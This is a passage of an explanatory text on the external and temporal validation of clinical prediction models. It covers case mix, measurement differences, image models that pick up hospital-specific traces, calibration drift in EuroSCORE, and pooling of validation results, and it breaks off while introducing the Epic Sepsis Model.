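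EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, has been tested in a setting that differed in both place and time. Researchers built it on data from eight European countries and validated it successfully in other European cohorts. In an Australian cohort, observed mortality was about half of what it predicted, even though the Australian patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. The model still ranked patients well. Altman and colleagues suggest differences in heart disease and access to care as possible reasons, but note that EuroSCORE rests on data from 1995 and may no longer fit surgery in Europe either. The Australian study alone can't separate the two explanations. Testing the model in a recent European cohort could, because if it overestimated risk there too, the model's age would be the likelier cause.

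Researchers rarely do temporal validation, even though a hospital that builds a model for its own use needs it most and usually already has the data. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* (2013) found 21 published external validations of prognostic models, of which 18 were geographical and three temporal. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. Seventeen had a geographical or institutional validation, four used an independent cohort, and none had a distinct temporal validation. *Artificial intelligence across the cataract care continuum* (2026) found external testing in 41 of 181 studies and temporal testing in two. These counts suggest that temporal validation is not simply an easier step that studies take before geographical or other external validation.

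Rankings also differ. *Systematic review of risk assessment tools for post-discharge mortality among children* uses a scale from the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group, numbered in the opposite direction from that of Justice and colleagues. A tool without external validation is at level 4, the lowest. It moves to level 3 after one external validation, to level 2 after broad validation in several settings, and to level 1 once researchers have studied its impact in use. Validation on any external sample is enough for level 3, even if the tool's future users see different kinds of patients.

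### Targeted validation and the validation gap

In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) define the term as estimating a model's performance in data that represent its intended population and setting. They use T-MACS, the chest pain model, to distinguish three kinds of external validation study.

To test one kind of generalisation, researchers use a single population and setting chosen to match the model's intended use. For example, researchers built T-MACS on data from one Manchester hospital and tested it in other Manchester hospitals. That study is a good match if doctors will use the model in Manchester, but it has limited value for a hospital in London, where a separate study is needed.

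Another kind of study covers several relevant populations and settings. To support introducing T-MACS throughout the United Kingdom, for example, researchers would test it in many British hospitals and examine how much its performance varies. Low variation would also give some confidence about its performance in British hospitals outside the study, which a test at a single hospital could not do.

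The remaining kind uses a dataset because it is available, without regard to the intended use. Researchers also tested T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand. That study offers little evidence for a British hospital, even though a ranking by geographical distance would place it highest. It would be very valuable to a hospital in Sydney. Whether a dataset is merely convenient therefore depends on the intended use, and analysts can often avoid an uninformative study by stating that use before choosing the data.

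*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* reports that most external validations use data that were already available or easy to collect locally. It also gives a good reason to keep some ranking of levels of generalisation: the more often a model performs well in different populations and settings, the more likely it is to work in an untested one. Whether variety of test settings or similarity to the place of use should count for more depends on whether that place is known. A manufacturer that can't list its future customers needs results from varied hospitals, while a hospital that can obtain its own records learns more from testing the model on them than from several studies abroad.

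When the validation data don't match the intended use, the differences between them form the validation gap. If T-MACS is used in London after being tested only in Manchester, the gap is the change of city. In the ambulance study, if a hospital had relied on the emergency department results, the gap would have been an earlier moment in the patient's illness, different staff and a different electrocardiogram item. Describing the gap lets a reader judge whether any of these differences could plausibly change the model's performance, and it may show that a full new study is unnecessary. Some gap in time always remains, because every model is used on patients after its validation has ended.

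The term "externally validated" does not specify which kind of generalisation was tested. *Clinically credible MRI radiogenomics in adult-type diffuse gliomas* (2026), a review of models that infer a brain tumour's genetics from scans, argues that a later cohort, another institution and a public dataset are "not interchangeable", and that the external test should resemble the change that matters clinically.

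### Stating exactly what a study estimates

To describe a validation gap, we need to describe both sides of it precisely. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, do this with estimands, a concept borrowed from clinical trials. An estimand is the exact quantity a study aims to estimate. "The c statistic of the model" is not yet an estimand, because it doesn't specify the patients, the place, the time, or the data the model was trained on.

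They ask researchers to specify six attributes. Three are static, meaning that they stay the same between development and use:

- the prediction task, including the outcome, the inputs and the timing;
- the model or learning algorithm under test, with any rival to compare it with;
- the performance criteria, such as the c statistic or a measure of calibration.

The other three are mutable, meaning they can differ between development and use. They are the clinical context (country, clinic, period, equipment and procedures), the patient population, and the technical requirements, such as a minimum number of training patients or complete data for each new patient.

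Researchers express the mutable attributes as three types of constraint. Some apply only to the test data, for example that the patients had their first symptoms less than 48 hours ago. These can't refer to the outcome, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction. Others apply only to the training data, for example that at least 5% of the patients had the outcome. The third type links the two datasets and defines the kind of generalisation, for example that the test patients come from a country absent from the training data, or arrive in the year after the training data end.

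A constraint of this last type also affects whether the study evaluates one model or the procedure that produced it, the same ambiguity as in a bootstrap-corrected c statistic. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients from 1990 to 2000 and never updates it. The gap between training and use grows every year, so the estimand changes. If the hospital instead retrains every year on the latest ten years, the gap stays constant, and it needs to know how well the procedure performs on average when applied to the following year. Leaving out one country at a time also evaluates the procedure.

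Alpers and Westphal recommend writing the specification twice, first as a theoretical estimand that describes the planned use, then as an empirical estimand that describes what the available data allow researchers to test. The two differ if, for example, a model is meant for new countries but all the data come from one country. The validation gap is the list of such differences.

The framework also covers events that interfere with predictions, chiefly treatment given after the prediction. Alpers and Westphal illustrate this with the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned 19,435 patients with suspected stroke in 36 countries to aspirin, heparin, both or neither between 1991 and 1996. In a clinic, doctors choose the treatment to suit the patient and might respond to the model's output, so a model built on the trial could give distorted risk estimates there.

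Once researchers have written down the constraints, these determine how to divide the data. Alpers and Westphal compared five estimands for the five countries with the most patients (the United Kingdom, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Poland). In each case, they used a random forest to predict death within 14 days from information available at the start.

| Question | Training data | Test data |
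|---|---|---|
| New patients from the same population? | A random four fifths of all patients | The remaining fifth |
| The following year? | One year | The next year |
| A new country? | Four countries | The fifth country |
| A new country in the following year? | Four countries in one year | The fifth country in the next year |
| The same country in the following year? | One country in one year | The same country in the next year |

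Alpers and Westphal tested each model twice, because comparing the c statistics of two different models would mix up the effect of the new country with the effect of different training data. With Poland left out, for instance, they ran five-fold cross-validation on patients from the other four countries and also tested each of the five models on the Polish patients. The difference between a model's two c statistics is the change due to the new country. Repeating this for every country gives 25 differences.

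On average the c statistic was 0.012 lower in the new country than in the original population. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.051 to a gain of 0.028, so the data are compatible with no loss or a fairly large one. Results also varied strongly between countries, with an estimated 73% of the variation in the differences beyond what chance alone would produce. In a second analysis, which accounted for the number of training patients, a model trained on 5,000 patients had an expected c statistic of 0.782 in the same population and 0.772 in a new country. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability under the analysis, was 0.730 to 0.833 for the same population and 0.665 to 0.881 for the new country. For a hospital in a sixth country, the doubling of that range matters more than the average loss of 0.01, because a c statistic of 0.67 and one of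 0.88 could lead to opposite decisions about using the model.

Moving only to the next year produced an average difference close to zero, while estimands involving particular countries showed losses of up to a few hundredths. This agrees with the usual ranking, but one year is a short gap, and the ordering did not appear in all the other sets of countries and learning algorithms that Alpers and Westphal tried. The trial probably also understates differences between ordinary hospitals, because every centre followed the same protocol for admitting patients and recording data. The example shows that the choice of estimand can change the result, but not how large the change would be for other models.

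The framework lets researchers list the differences between a study and the intended use, but it doesn't provide a way to score how serious they are. A developer with a small dataset from one clinic can't carry out most of the splits in the table, and can only record the differences that remain untested.

Papers that report an external validation often don't make clear what kind of generalisation it tested. Alpers and Westphal searched the medical database PubMed for papers that develop or validate clinical prediction models, and found 33 from 2001 and 4,354 from 2025. Only one of the 2001 papers (3%) described an external validation in its title or abstract, compared with 14% of the 2025 papers. They then read all 90 papers from 2021 that their search had flagged as describing one. Seventeen only mentioned external validation as future work, 23 reported one without making clear what kind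 of generalisation it tested, and 50 were specific. When the two reviewers disagreed about a paper, they counted the more favourable reading, so the true number of vague papers may be higher.

Of the 90 papers, 33 tested a model at another site, 20 in another setting or population, and 18 in a later period. Many did more than one of these. Of the 50 specific papers, 29 tested two or more kinds of generalisation. Six of those 29 tested the kinds separately. In the other 23 the kinds overlapped. For example, if the only test data came from another hospital in a later year, it was impossible to tell which change caused a fall in performance.

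Of the 90 papers, 51 called for further validation, but 27 of these did not specify which kind. Fifteen papers mentioned a need to test the model in another setting or population, and only one mentioned a need to test it in a later period.

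## Why does a model perform differently in another hospital or another year?

Good internal validation removes optimism from the estimate of a model's performance. If performance still changes at another hospital or in a later year by more than chance would explain, the patients, their treatment or the way staff record the data must differ. Some of these differences lower the c statistic even though every predicted risk is still correct. Others worsen calibration without changing how the model ranks patients.

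### Case mix

Case mix is the distribution of patient characteristics in a population. Ranking patients is easier when some have a risk of 2% and others 80% than when everyone's risk lies between 10% and 20%. A change in case mix therefore alters the c statistic even if the model is correct in both places.

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived a formula for the size of this effect. It applies when a model's log-odds score is normally distributed among patients with the outcome and among patients without it, with the same standard deviation s in both groups. Under these conditions, each extra point of score raises the actual log-odds of the outcome by the distance between the two group means divided by s². In a correct model, one point of score must raise the log-odds by exactly one, so the distance between the means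 is s². Now draw one patient at random from each group. The difference between their scores has a mean of s² and a standard deviation of s√2. The c statistic is the probability that this difference is positive:

c = Φ(s² / (s√2)) = Φ(s/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose a model predicts risk correctly both in general practice, where s is 1.4, and in a specialist clinic, where s is 0.8 because family doctors refer patients who resemble one another. Its c statistic is 0.84 in general practice and 0.71 in the clinic. Some researchers declare a model valid if its c statistic exceeds a fixed value such as 0.8. This model would meet that criterion in general practice and fail it in the clinic, although its predicted risks are equally correct in both. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues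 (2023) reject the criterion as unscientific.

Austin and Steyerberg tested a formula that estimates a model's c statistic from the spread of its scores, using data on 9,298 patients in Ontario who had had a heart attack. The formula gave 0.855 for a model that predicted death within 30 days from 33 characteristics, and the actual value was 0.853. It was less accurate for age alone, giving 0.790 when the actual value was 0.759, probably because age was further from a normal distribution than the combined score. A hospital can use the formula to estimate roughly what c statistic a correct model would reach among its own patients. A clearly lower result suggests a cause other than case mix.

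Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer*, tested six models for ovarian tumours, including ADNEX, on 4,905 women at 17 centres. In specialist oncology centres, 26% of the women had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% in the other centres. The models' c statistics ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 in the oncology centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere.

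Discrimination was poorer still among the 1,958 women whose doctors monitored the mass with at least one further scan instead of operating straight away, only 2% of whom had cancer. The oldest model, the risk of malignancy index, had a c statistic of 0.76 in this group, compared with 0.89 in all the women, and the newer models had 0.87 to 0.89. The researchers suggest that discrimination was poorer because these masses were more alike. Most looked clearly benign, and most of the few malignant ones were borderline tumours, which can look benign too. The models also overestimated these women's risk, because they were developed using data only from women who had surgery.

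Differences in case mix rarely explain all of a drop in performance. When researchers tested 104 cardiovascular models on new data, these differences accounted for about a third of the fall in the median c statistic.

### Why diagnostic and prognostic models respond differently

The formula applies when the model remains correct, but a change in case mix can also make a model incorrect. Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that this depends on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the reverse.

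In prognosis, the inputs usually come before the outcome, as when age and diabetes contribute to a later heart attack. A diabetes clinic sees more people with diabetes than a general practice does, but if people with the same inputs have the same risk in both places, a correct model stays correct and well calibrated. Its c statistic still changes with the spread of risks among the patients.

In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the findings. A stroke causes the same changes on a brain scan whether strokes are rare or common among the patients scanned. The model's scores therefore have the same distribution in every hospital among patients with a stroke, and also among patients without one, so the c statistic stays the same. But calibration fails, because the same scan implies a higher probability of stroke where strokes are more common.

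The size of the calibration error follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose a model predicts risk correctly where 10% of tumours are malignant, and that malignant tumours look the same in every centre, as do benign ones. In a centre where 26% are malignant, the odds of malignancy before any test are 26/74 instead of 10/90, which is 3.2 times as high. Every patient's true odds are then 3.2 times what the model predicts, so a woman with a predicted risk of 20% has an actual risk of 44%. ADNEX includes the type of centre as an input to allow for this difference.

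Van Amsterdam tested part of the theory on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the change in the c statistic between the original study and the validation was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models. The data had no usable information on calibration, so the half of the theory that concerns calibration remains untested.

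The ovarian models don't fully fit the theory, because they are diagnostic but their c statistics differed between types of centre. One reason for the difference is that the mix of malignant tumours varies, and a centre may see more advanced cancers or more borderline ones. Van Amsterdam acknowledges this problem and also notes that many diagnostic models use causes of the disease, such as age, as inputs. The theory is best read as describing two pure cases, with most real models somewhere between them.

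If a model's c statistic and calibration are both unchanged in a new hospital, the most likely explanation is that the hospital's patients are similar to the original ones, so the study was not a demanding test. There is better evidence that a prognostic model will work elsewhere when its calibration stays the same but its c statistic changes.

### Baseline risk and treatment

Patients with identical inputs can have different risks in different hospitals because a model never includes everything that affects the outcome. For instance, better surgical care at one hospital may lower every patient's risk of dying. If it lowers everyone's log-odds by the same amount, the order of patients does not change and the c statistic barely changes, but every predicted risk is too high. Changes in baseline risk therefore mainly affect calibration.

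*The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) describes several reasons why a model's performance can change between hospitals or years. Survival improved in intensive care units that began to ventilate patients with smaller breaths, so models from before the change no longer fit. Predictions of death from covid-19 in intensive care depend heavily on whom the unit admits, which depends on how many beds are free. Two units can admit patients with the same recorded age and blood oxygen but different chances of survival.

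Treatment can also change the relation between one input and the outcome, which is harder to repair. Futoma and colleagues cite pneumonia data in which patients with asthma died less often than patients without it. Doctors knew that the patients with asthma were at high risk and gave them more intensive care, which lowered their mortality. A model fitted to such data gives asthma a negative weight, and its predictions are accurate as long as the intensive care continues.

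At a hospital that treats patients with asthma like everyone else, the model would rank some of the highest-risk patients among the lowest-risk. Discrimination and calibration would both suffer, and correcting the average risk would not help because the error is specific to one group of patients. Using the model to decide who needs less care would be worse, because patients with asthma could lose the treatment that had kept their risk low.

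Local customs can affect the outcome a model predicts. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, and that decision depends partly on the patient's wishes. Futoma and colleagues point out that a model of hospital mortality therefore largely predicts whose treatment will stop. Such a model may do badly where doctors and families make these decisions differently, even if the patients are equally ill.

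### Measurement and definitions

The same input can also have a different meaning in another hospital, because laboratories use different test kits and some inputs depend on judgement. For example, the Wells score, which estimates the probability of a blood clot in the lung, includes a doctor's judgement of whether another diagnosis is less likely than a clot. Two doctors judging this for the same patient agree with a kappa of about 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

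Clinicians can record different answers even to a plain factual question. In a study described by Van Calster and colleagues (2023), 40 clinicians in 19 hospitals examined 2,407 women with ovarian tumours. The proportion of women recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician. A later survey found that clinicians who recorded high proportions had asked more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

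A model can do worse where staff measure its inputs more carefully. Suppose half the patients in a hospital have a disease. A blood marker has a mean of 1 in patients with the disease and 0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The hospital's laboratory adds random error with the same standard deviation, so the recorded values have a variance of 2. The correct weight for the marker is the distance between the means divided by the variance, or 1/2. A model with this weight has a c statistic of 0.69 and perfect calibration.

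Suppose the hospital's model is now used at a second hospital with similar patients and a laboratory that measures the marker without error. The marker separates the patients better there, and the c statistic rises to 0.76. But the variance is now 1, so the correct weight is 1, twice the weight in the model. The calibration slope is 2, so the predictions are too moderate. Patients with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of 94%, and those with a predicted risk of 20% have an actual risk of 6%. If a model is instead developed with the precise laboratory and moved to the imprecise one, the c statistic falls from 0.76 to 0.69 and the slope falls to 0.5.

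Most models have several inputs. If one of them is measured more or less precisely than it was in the development data, the model's relative weights are no longer the best ones, and it ranks patients less well than it would if refitted.

Definitions of the outcome vary too. A review of 27 studies of delirium models found about ten ways of detecting delirium, including several questionnaires, observation by ward nurses and a later search of the notes. Some studies checked patients once a day and others more often, and the recorded incidence varied widely. Staff who check more thoroughly will find more delirium, so a model developed on a ward with less thorough checks will seem to underestimate risk on theirs.

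For some conditions, experts disagree even when they look at the same evidence. When seven radiologists judged whether each of 100 chest X-rays showed pneumonia, they all agreed on 52. A model that reproduces one hospital's labels may therefore seem to perform badly at another partly because the second hospital's radiologists use a different threshold for diagnosing pneumonia.

### Images that identify the hospital

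A model that takes a whole image as input can use differences in equipment that its developers never meant to include. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system (*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, 2019). On X-rays of other patients from the same system, its c statistic for fracture was 0.78.

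The researchers suspected that the network's predictions were not based on the bone. X-rays carry traces of the machine that took them, and another network identified the scanner model from the image with a c statistic of 1.00. Scanners and fractures are related because hospitals send patients with different complaints to different departments, which use different scanners. Even without the image, records of how the hospital had handled each patient, such as the scanner used and whether the doctor had marked the request as urgent, predicted fracture with a c statistic of 0.89.

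To find out how much the network relied on such traces, Badgeley and colleagues built new test sets in which they paired each X-ray showing a fracture with one without a fracture from a similar patient. The network's original c statistic was 0.78. It was 0.76 after matching on age and sex, 0.67 after also matching on body mass index, pain and recent falls, and 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58) after also matching on scanner, department and other hospital factors. The network then did no better than chance, so its original performance had come almost entirely from recognising the kind of patient and how the hospital had handled them. There is therefore no reason to expect the same result at a hospital with other scanners and routines.

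Not every image model has this weakness. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the experiment with a hip-fracture network from Adelaide, and its c statistic stayed at 0.99 after matching, although they had fewer hospital factors to match on. The Adelaide developers had trained on many more fractures than the New York team, cropped each image to the hip joint and kept more detail. The New York network was trained on only 572 X-rays with fractures, all reduced to 299 by 299 pixels.

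In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested how well such models work at other hospitals, using 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) in Maryland and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had a c statistic of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

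The first figure, which pools both hospitals, is misleading even for the two hospitals that supplied the training data. The network's c statistic was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The pooled figure is higher because in nearly three quarters of the pairs used to calculate it, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it from NIH. A network can rank such a pair correctly by recognising the hospital, and a separate network recognised it in more than 99.9% of images from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that radiographers place in the corner of the picture. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave a c statistic of 0.861.

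Zech and colleagues then varied this effect deliberately. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% had pneumonia overall, and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With 5% in each hospital, the c statistic was 0.739 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the same two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the more a network could gain from recognising the hospital, the better it did in internal testing and the worse it did in Indiana.

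Calibration was also poor when a network trained at one hospital was tested at the other. The calibration slope was 0.047 for a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, and 10.4 for one trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai. At least some of this came from labelling rather than from differences in patients, because the researchers labelled the Mount Sinai images more liberally, counting pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

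The problem can also arise within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network separated X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, because the departments used machines from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the machine as a clue to the diagnosis, and would lose that clue if the machines were replaced.

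### Operational inputs

Many models deliberately use information about how care is delivered. Hospital records contain the result of a blood test, when a doctor ordered it and how long after the previous one. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study of laboratory tests associated with death, in which the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did for 68% of the tests. A blood test ordered at three in the morning usually means that somebody was worried about the patient. Such inputs can greatly improve a model where it was built, but they depend on local habits. The time of the order would be useless in a hospital that runs the test on every patient every night.

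Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, measured how well such information transfers. Pike trained models on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC database to predict death in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The study compared three sets of inputs. The smallest contained mainly the latest measurements, the second added trends and variability over the 48 hours, and the largest also included observation patterns, meaning how often and when staff took each measurement. Pike then tested the models on 21,682 later patients at the same hospital and 43,878 patients in 204 other hospitals. The table shows the c statistics.

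| Inputs | Later patients, same hospital | Patients in 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest measurements | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus observation patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends helped everywhere, presumably because a falling blood pressure means much the same in any hospital, but observation patterns helped only in Boston. Pike's main measure was log loss, an average penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to what happened. Adding observation patterns reduced log loss by 0.0056 in the later Boston patients. In the other hospitals, log loss rose by 0.0011 (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.0009 to a rise of 0.0036), so there was no clear benefit or harm. The harm was clearer when each hospital counted equally regardless of size, with a rise of 0.0034.

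A purely temporal validation in Boston would therefore have favoured the model with observation patterns. That would have been the right choice for Boston, but the simpler model was at least as good at other hospitals.

Pike also reversed the experiment, training on the many hospitals. Observation patterns then improved predictions both in hospitals left out of the training data and in Boston, even when Pike cut the training data to 7,762 patients to match the original size. Adding more Boston patients to the original training data had not achieved this. A likely explanation is that data from many hospitals reflect many measurement habits, so a model trained on them cannot rely on those of a single hospital. Pike cautions that the two databases differ in other ways, so the variety of hospitals may not be the only reason.

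Models with observation patterns were also more sensitive to changes in the records. Pike deleted the last 12 hours of measurements and compared the effect with deleting the same number at random. Log loss rose by 0.032 for the model with observation patterns and by 0.007 for the model without them. These deletions were artificial, but a new monitoring system or a shortage of nurses could change real records in similar ways.

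### Drift over time

All of these mechanisms can also operate within one hospital over time, and statisticians call the resulting loss of performance drift. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) followed seven kinds of regression and machine-learning model in American hospitals for military veterans. The models predicted hospital-acquired kidney injury and death within 30 days of admission. In all seven, discrimination remained stable while calibration deteriorated, though less in the random forests and neural networks than in the regressions.

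The developers trained the kidney injury models on admissions from 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The c statistic stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk. The proportion of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, even though later patients were older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. Those changes in the patients might have raised the predicted number of injuries, so the baseline risk for a given kind of patient had probably fallen.

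EuroSCORE drifted in the same direction and much further. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues gives figures for 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011:

| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| O:E ratio | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients, perhaps because better anaesthesia and aftercare had made them more willing to, and predicted mortality rose by about a third. Observed mortality fell by about a third, which a change in case mix alone would not explain. The c statistic varied between 0.79 and 0.85 without any steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have missed this change.

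The model's age was therefore probably an important cause of its twofold overestimate in Australia as well.

The trend continued after 2011. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers a complete national series from 2002 to 2016, reports that the average predicted mortality of patients in their seventies rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while their observed mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model*, a Dutch study, attributes the overestimation of mortality to better care around the operation. The error was largest in high-risk patients, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, so a uniform correction would not have been enough. The successor model, EuroSCORE II, was better calibrated when it appeared in 2012.

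Drift can have causes other than changes in patients or treatment. *Validation is not enough* (2026), a study of AI systems already in clinical use, found that calibration worsened earlier than discrimination, and by more. The deterioration was more closely associated with operational changes, such as more missing inputs and slower data delivery, than with changes in patient demographics. This doesn't prove that the operational changes were the cause, but a hospital that tracks only its patients' age and illnesses could miss the warning signs. Using a model can also change the data, which is one reason given in the protocol for updating T-MACS for expecting the model's performance to decline.

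How much drift matters depends on the decisions that doctors base on the model. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium in several hospitals. Discrimination was stable over the years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but this did not affect the models' net benefit. If a predicted risk drifts from 40% to 50%, a doctor who acts at 10% will still make the same decision, but a much smaller error close to the threshold can change the treatment of many patients.

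## How much performance do models lose at external validation?

Gulati and colleagues tested 104 published models for cardiovascular disease on patients from clinical trials. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) report that the median c statistic fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in the trials, so the typical model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

Trials admit patients by strict criteria, which narrows the case mix. Adjusting for this raised the median to 0.68. The models also did better in trials whose patients closely resembled the development patients. Some of the remaining fall probably reflects optimism in the developers' figure of 0.76, which a careful internal validation would have removed, rather than differences between places. The gap of 0.12 therefore combines optimism, case mix and real failure to transport, and only the effect of case mix has been estimated.

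### From almost no loss to total loss

Optimism matters less when one team builds and tests all the models in the same way. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) did this for models that predict death in hospital, using about 70,000 stays in 179 US hospitals. When they moved models between hospitals, the median c statistic at the new hospital was 0.80 (interquartile range 0.78 to 0.83) and the median calibration slope was 0.85 (0.73 to 0.98). *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) cites this study as evidence that differences between hospitals significantly affect performance. The calibration slopes support that claim, but the models still ranked patients fairly well at new hospitals.

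Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed deep-learning algorithms (large neural networks) for radiological diagnosis. Of 86 algorithms, 70 did worse on external data than on internal data. On a scale from 0 to 1, 42 algorithms lost at least 0.05, including 21 that lost at least 0.10. About half of the algorithms lost less than 0.05 or nothing, although Youssef and colleagues summarise these results as a decline in almost all models.

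Models that predict acute kidney injury in intensive care vary just as much. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, list both internal and external c statistics. One model fell slightly from 0.902 to 0.889 and another rose from 0.940 to 0.951, while others fell from 0.853 to 0.755, from 0.880 to 0.780 and from 0.787 to 0.656. One team tested its model on two outside datasets, and the c statistic fell from 0.799 internally to 0.763 in the first and 0.676 in the second. Testing on only one of them would have suggested either a small loss (0.036) or a large one (0.123).

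In the worst case, Chekroud and colleagues (*Science*, 2024) trained models on trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond. The models predicted well within the trial they were trained on but no better than chance in the other trials. Training on several trials together did not improve predictions for the trial left out, whereas training on many hospitals did help in Pike's intensive-care data. The recorded characteristics of people with schizophrenia may have little relationship to drug response that holds across trials.

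### The average and the next hospital

When external tests of a model disagree, a hospital needs to know how well the model does on average and how far its own result may be from that average. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate both with a model by Wang and colleagues that predicts death in hospital from covid-19. Researchers tested it on individual patient data from 24 cohorts in 16 countries. The cohorts had between 25 and 25,056 patients, with a median of 283, and the average age of patients in each cohort ranged from 45 to 71.

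The usual way to combine such results is random-effects pooling. It assumes that every cohort has its own true c statistic and that these true values scatter around an average in a bell curve with standard deviation τ. A cohort's measured value then differs from the average for two reasons: its true value is different, and its limited number of patients adds a chance error, with standard error s. Each cohort counts towards the average with the weight

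weight = 1 / (s² + τ²)

Analysts usually do the calculation on the log-odds of the c statistic, where the Wang results imply a τ of about 0.3. Suppose the standard error is 0.2 in a cohort of 283 patients and 0.02 in the cohort of 25,056. If all cohorts shared one true value, τ would be 0 and the large cohort would get 100 times the weight of the small one. With a τ of 0.3, it gets only 1.4 times the weight, because a larger cohort reduces sampling error but not the variation between cohorts.

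The pooled c statistic was 0.77. A confidence interval around it would describe the uncertainty about the average, which shrinks as researchers add cohorts. A new hospital needs the prediction interval, the range in which its own true value should fall:

prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier of about 2.07 for 24 cohorts. Adding cohorts shrinks SE towards zero but not τ, which reflects real differences between places. For the Wang model, the 95% prediction interval ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The model might therefore be poor in one hospital and very good in another, and a hospital can't tell from the average of 0.77 which to expect. The interval is also valid only if the new hospital resembles the 24 cohorts, so performance at a hospital treating vaccinated patients in a later year might fall outside it.

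### Losing calibration and losing discrimination

The same model's O:E ratio averaged 0.65, with a prediction interval from 0.23 to 1.89. At a hospital where the model predicts an average mortality of 20%, the true mortality could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 38%. If the logarithms of the ratios follow a normal distribution, as assumed, only about one new hospital in four would have a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25.

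The calibration slope, by contrast, averaged 0.50, with a narrow prediction interval of 0.34 to 0.66, well below 1. The predictions were too extreme at nearly every hospital, which suggests a fault in the model itself, probably overfitting. A single correction to the slope would suit most hospitals, but no single correction would fix the average predicted risk, because the model overestimated mortality in some places and underestimated it in others.

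Van Calster and colleagues conclude that place and time usually affect calibration more than discrimination. Calibration is also easier to restore, because an analyst with local data can shift or rescale the predictions, but this cannot restore lost discrimination. The fall in discrimination from 0.76 to 0.64 in the cardiovascular models is therefore more serious than an equally noticeable error in average risk, provided that somebody corrects that error. Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, note growing evidence that widely used cardiovascular models often need such local adjustment.

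A hospital needs to measure a model's calibration error before correcting it, but only 12 of the 169 studies in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* assessed calibration.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, also supplies those hospitals with prediction models. Its sepsis model is among the most widely used in medicine. Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic developed the first version of the model, a logistic regression, on data from three health systems. Several times an hour, the model calculated a score from 0 to 100 from each patient's record, and the system alerted doctors when the score passed a threshold chosen by the hospital.

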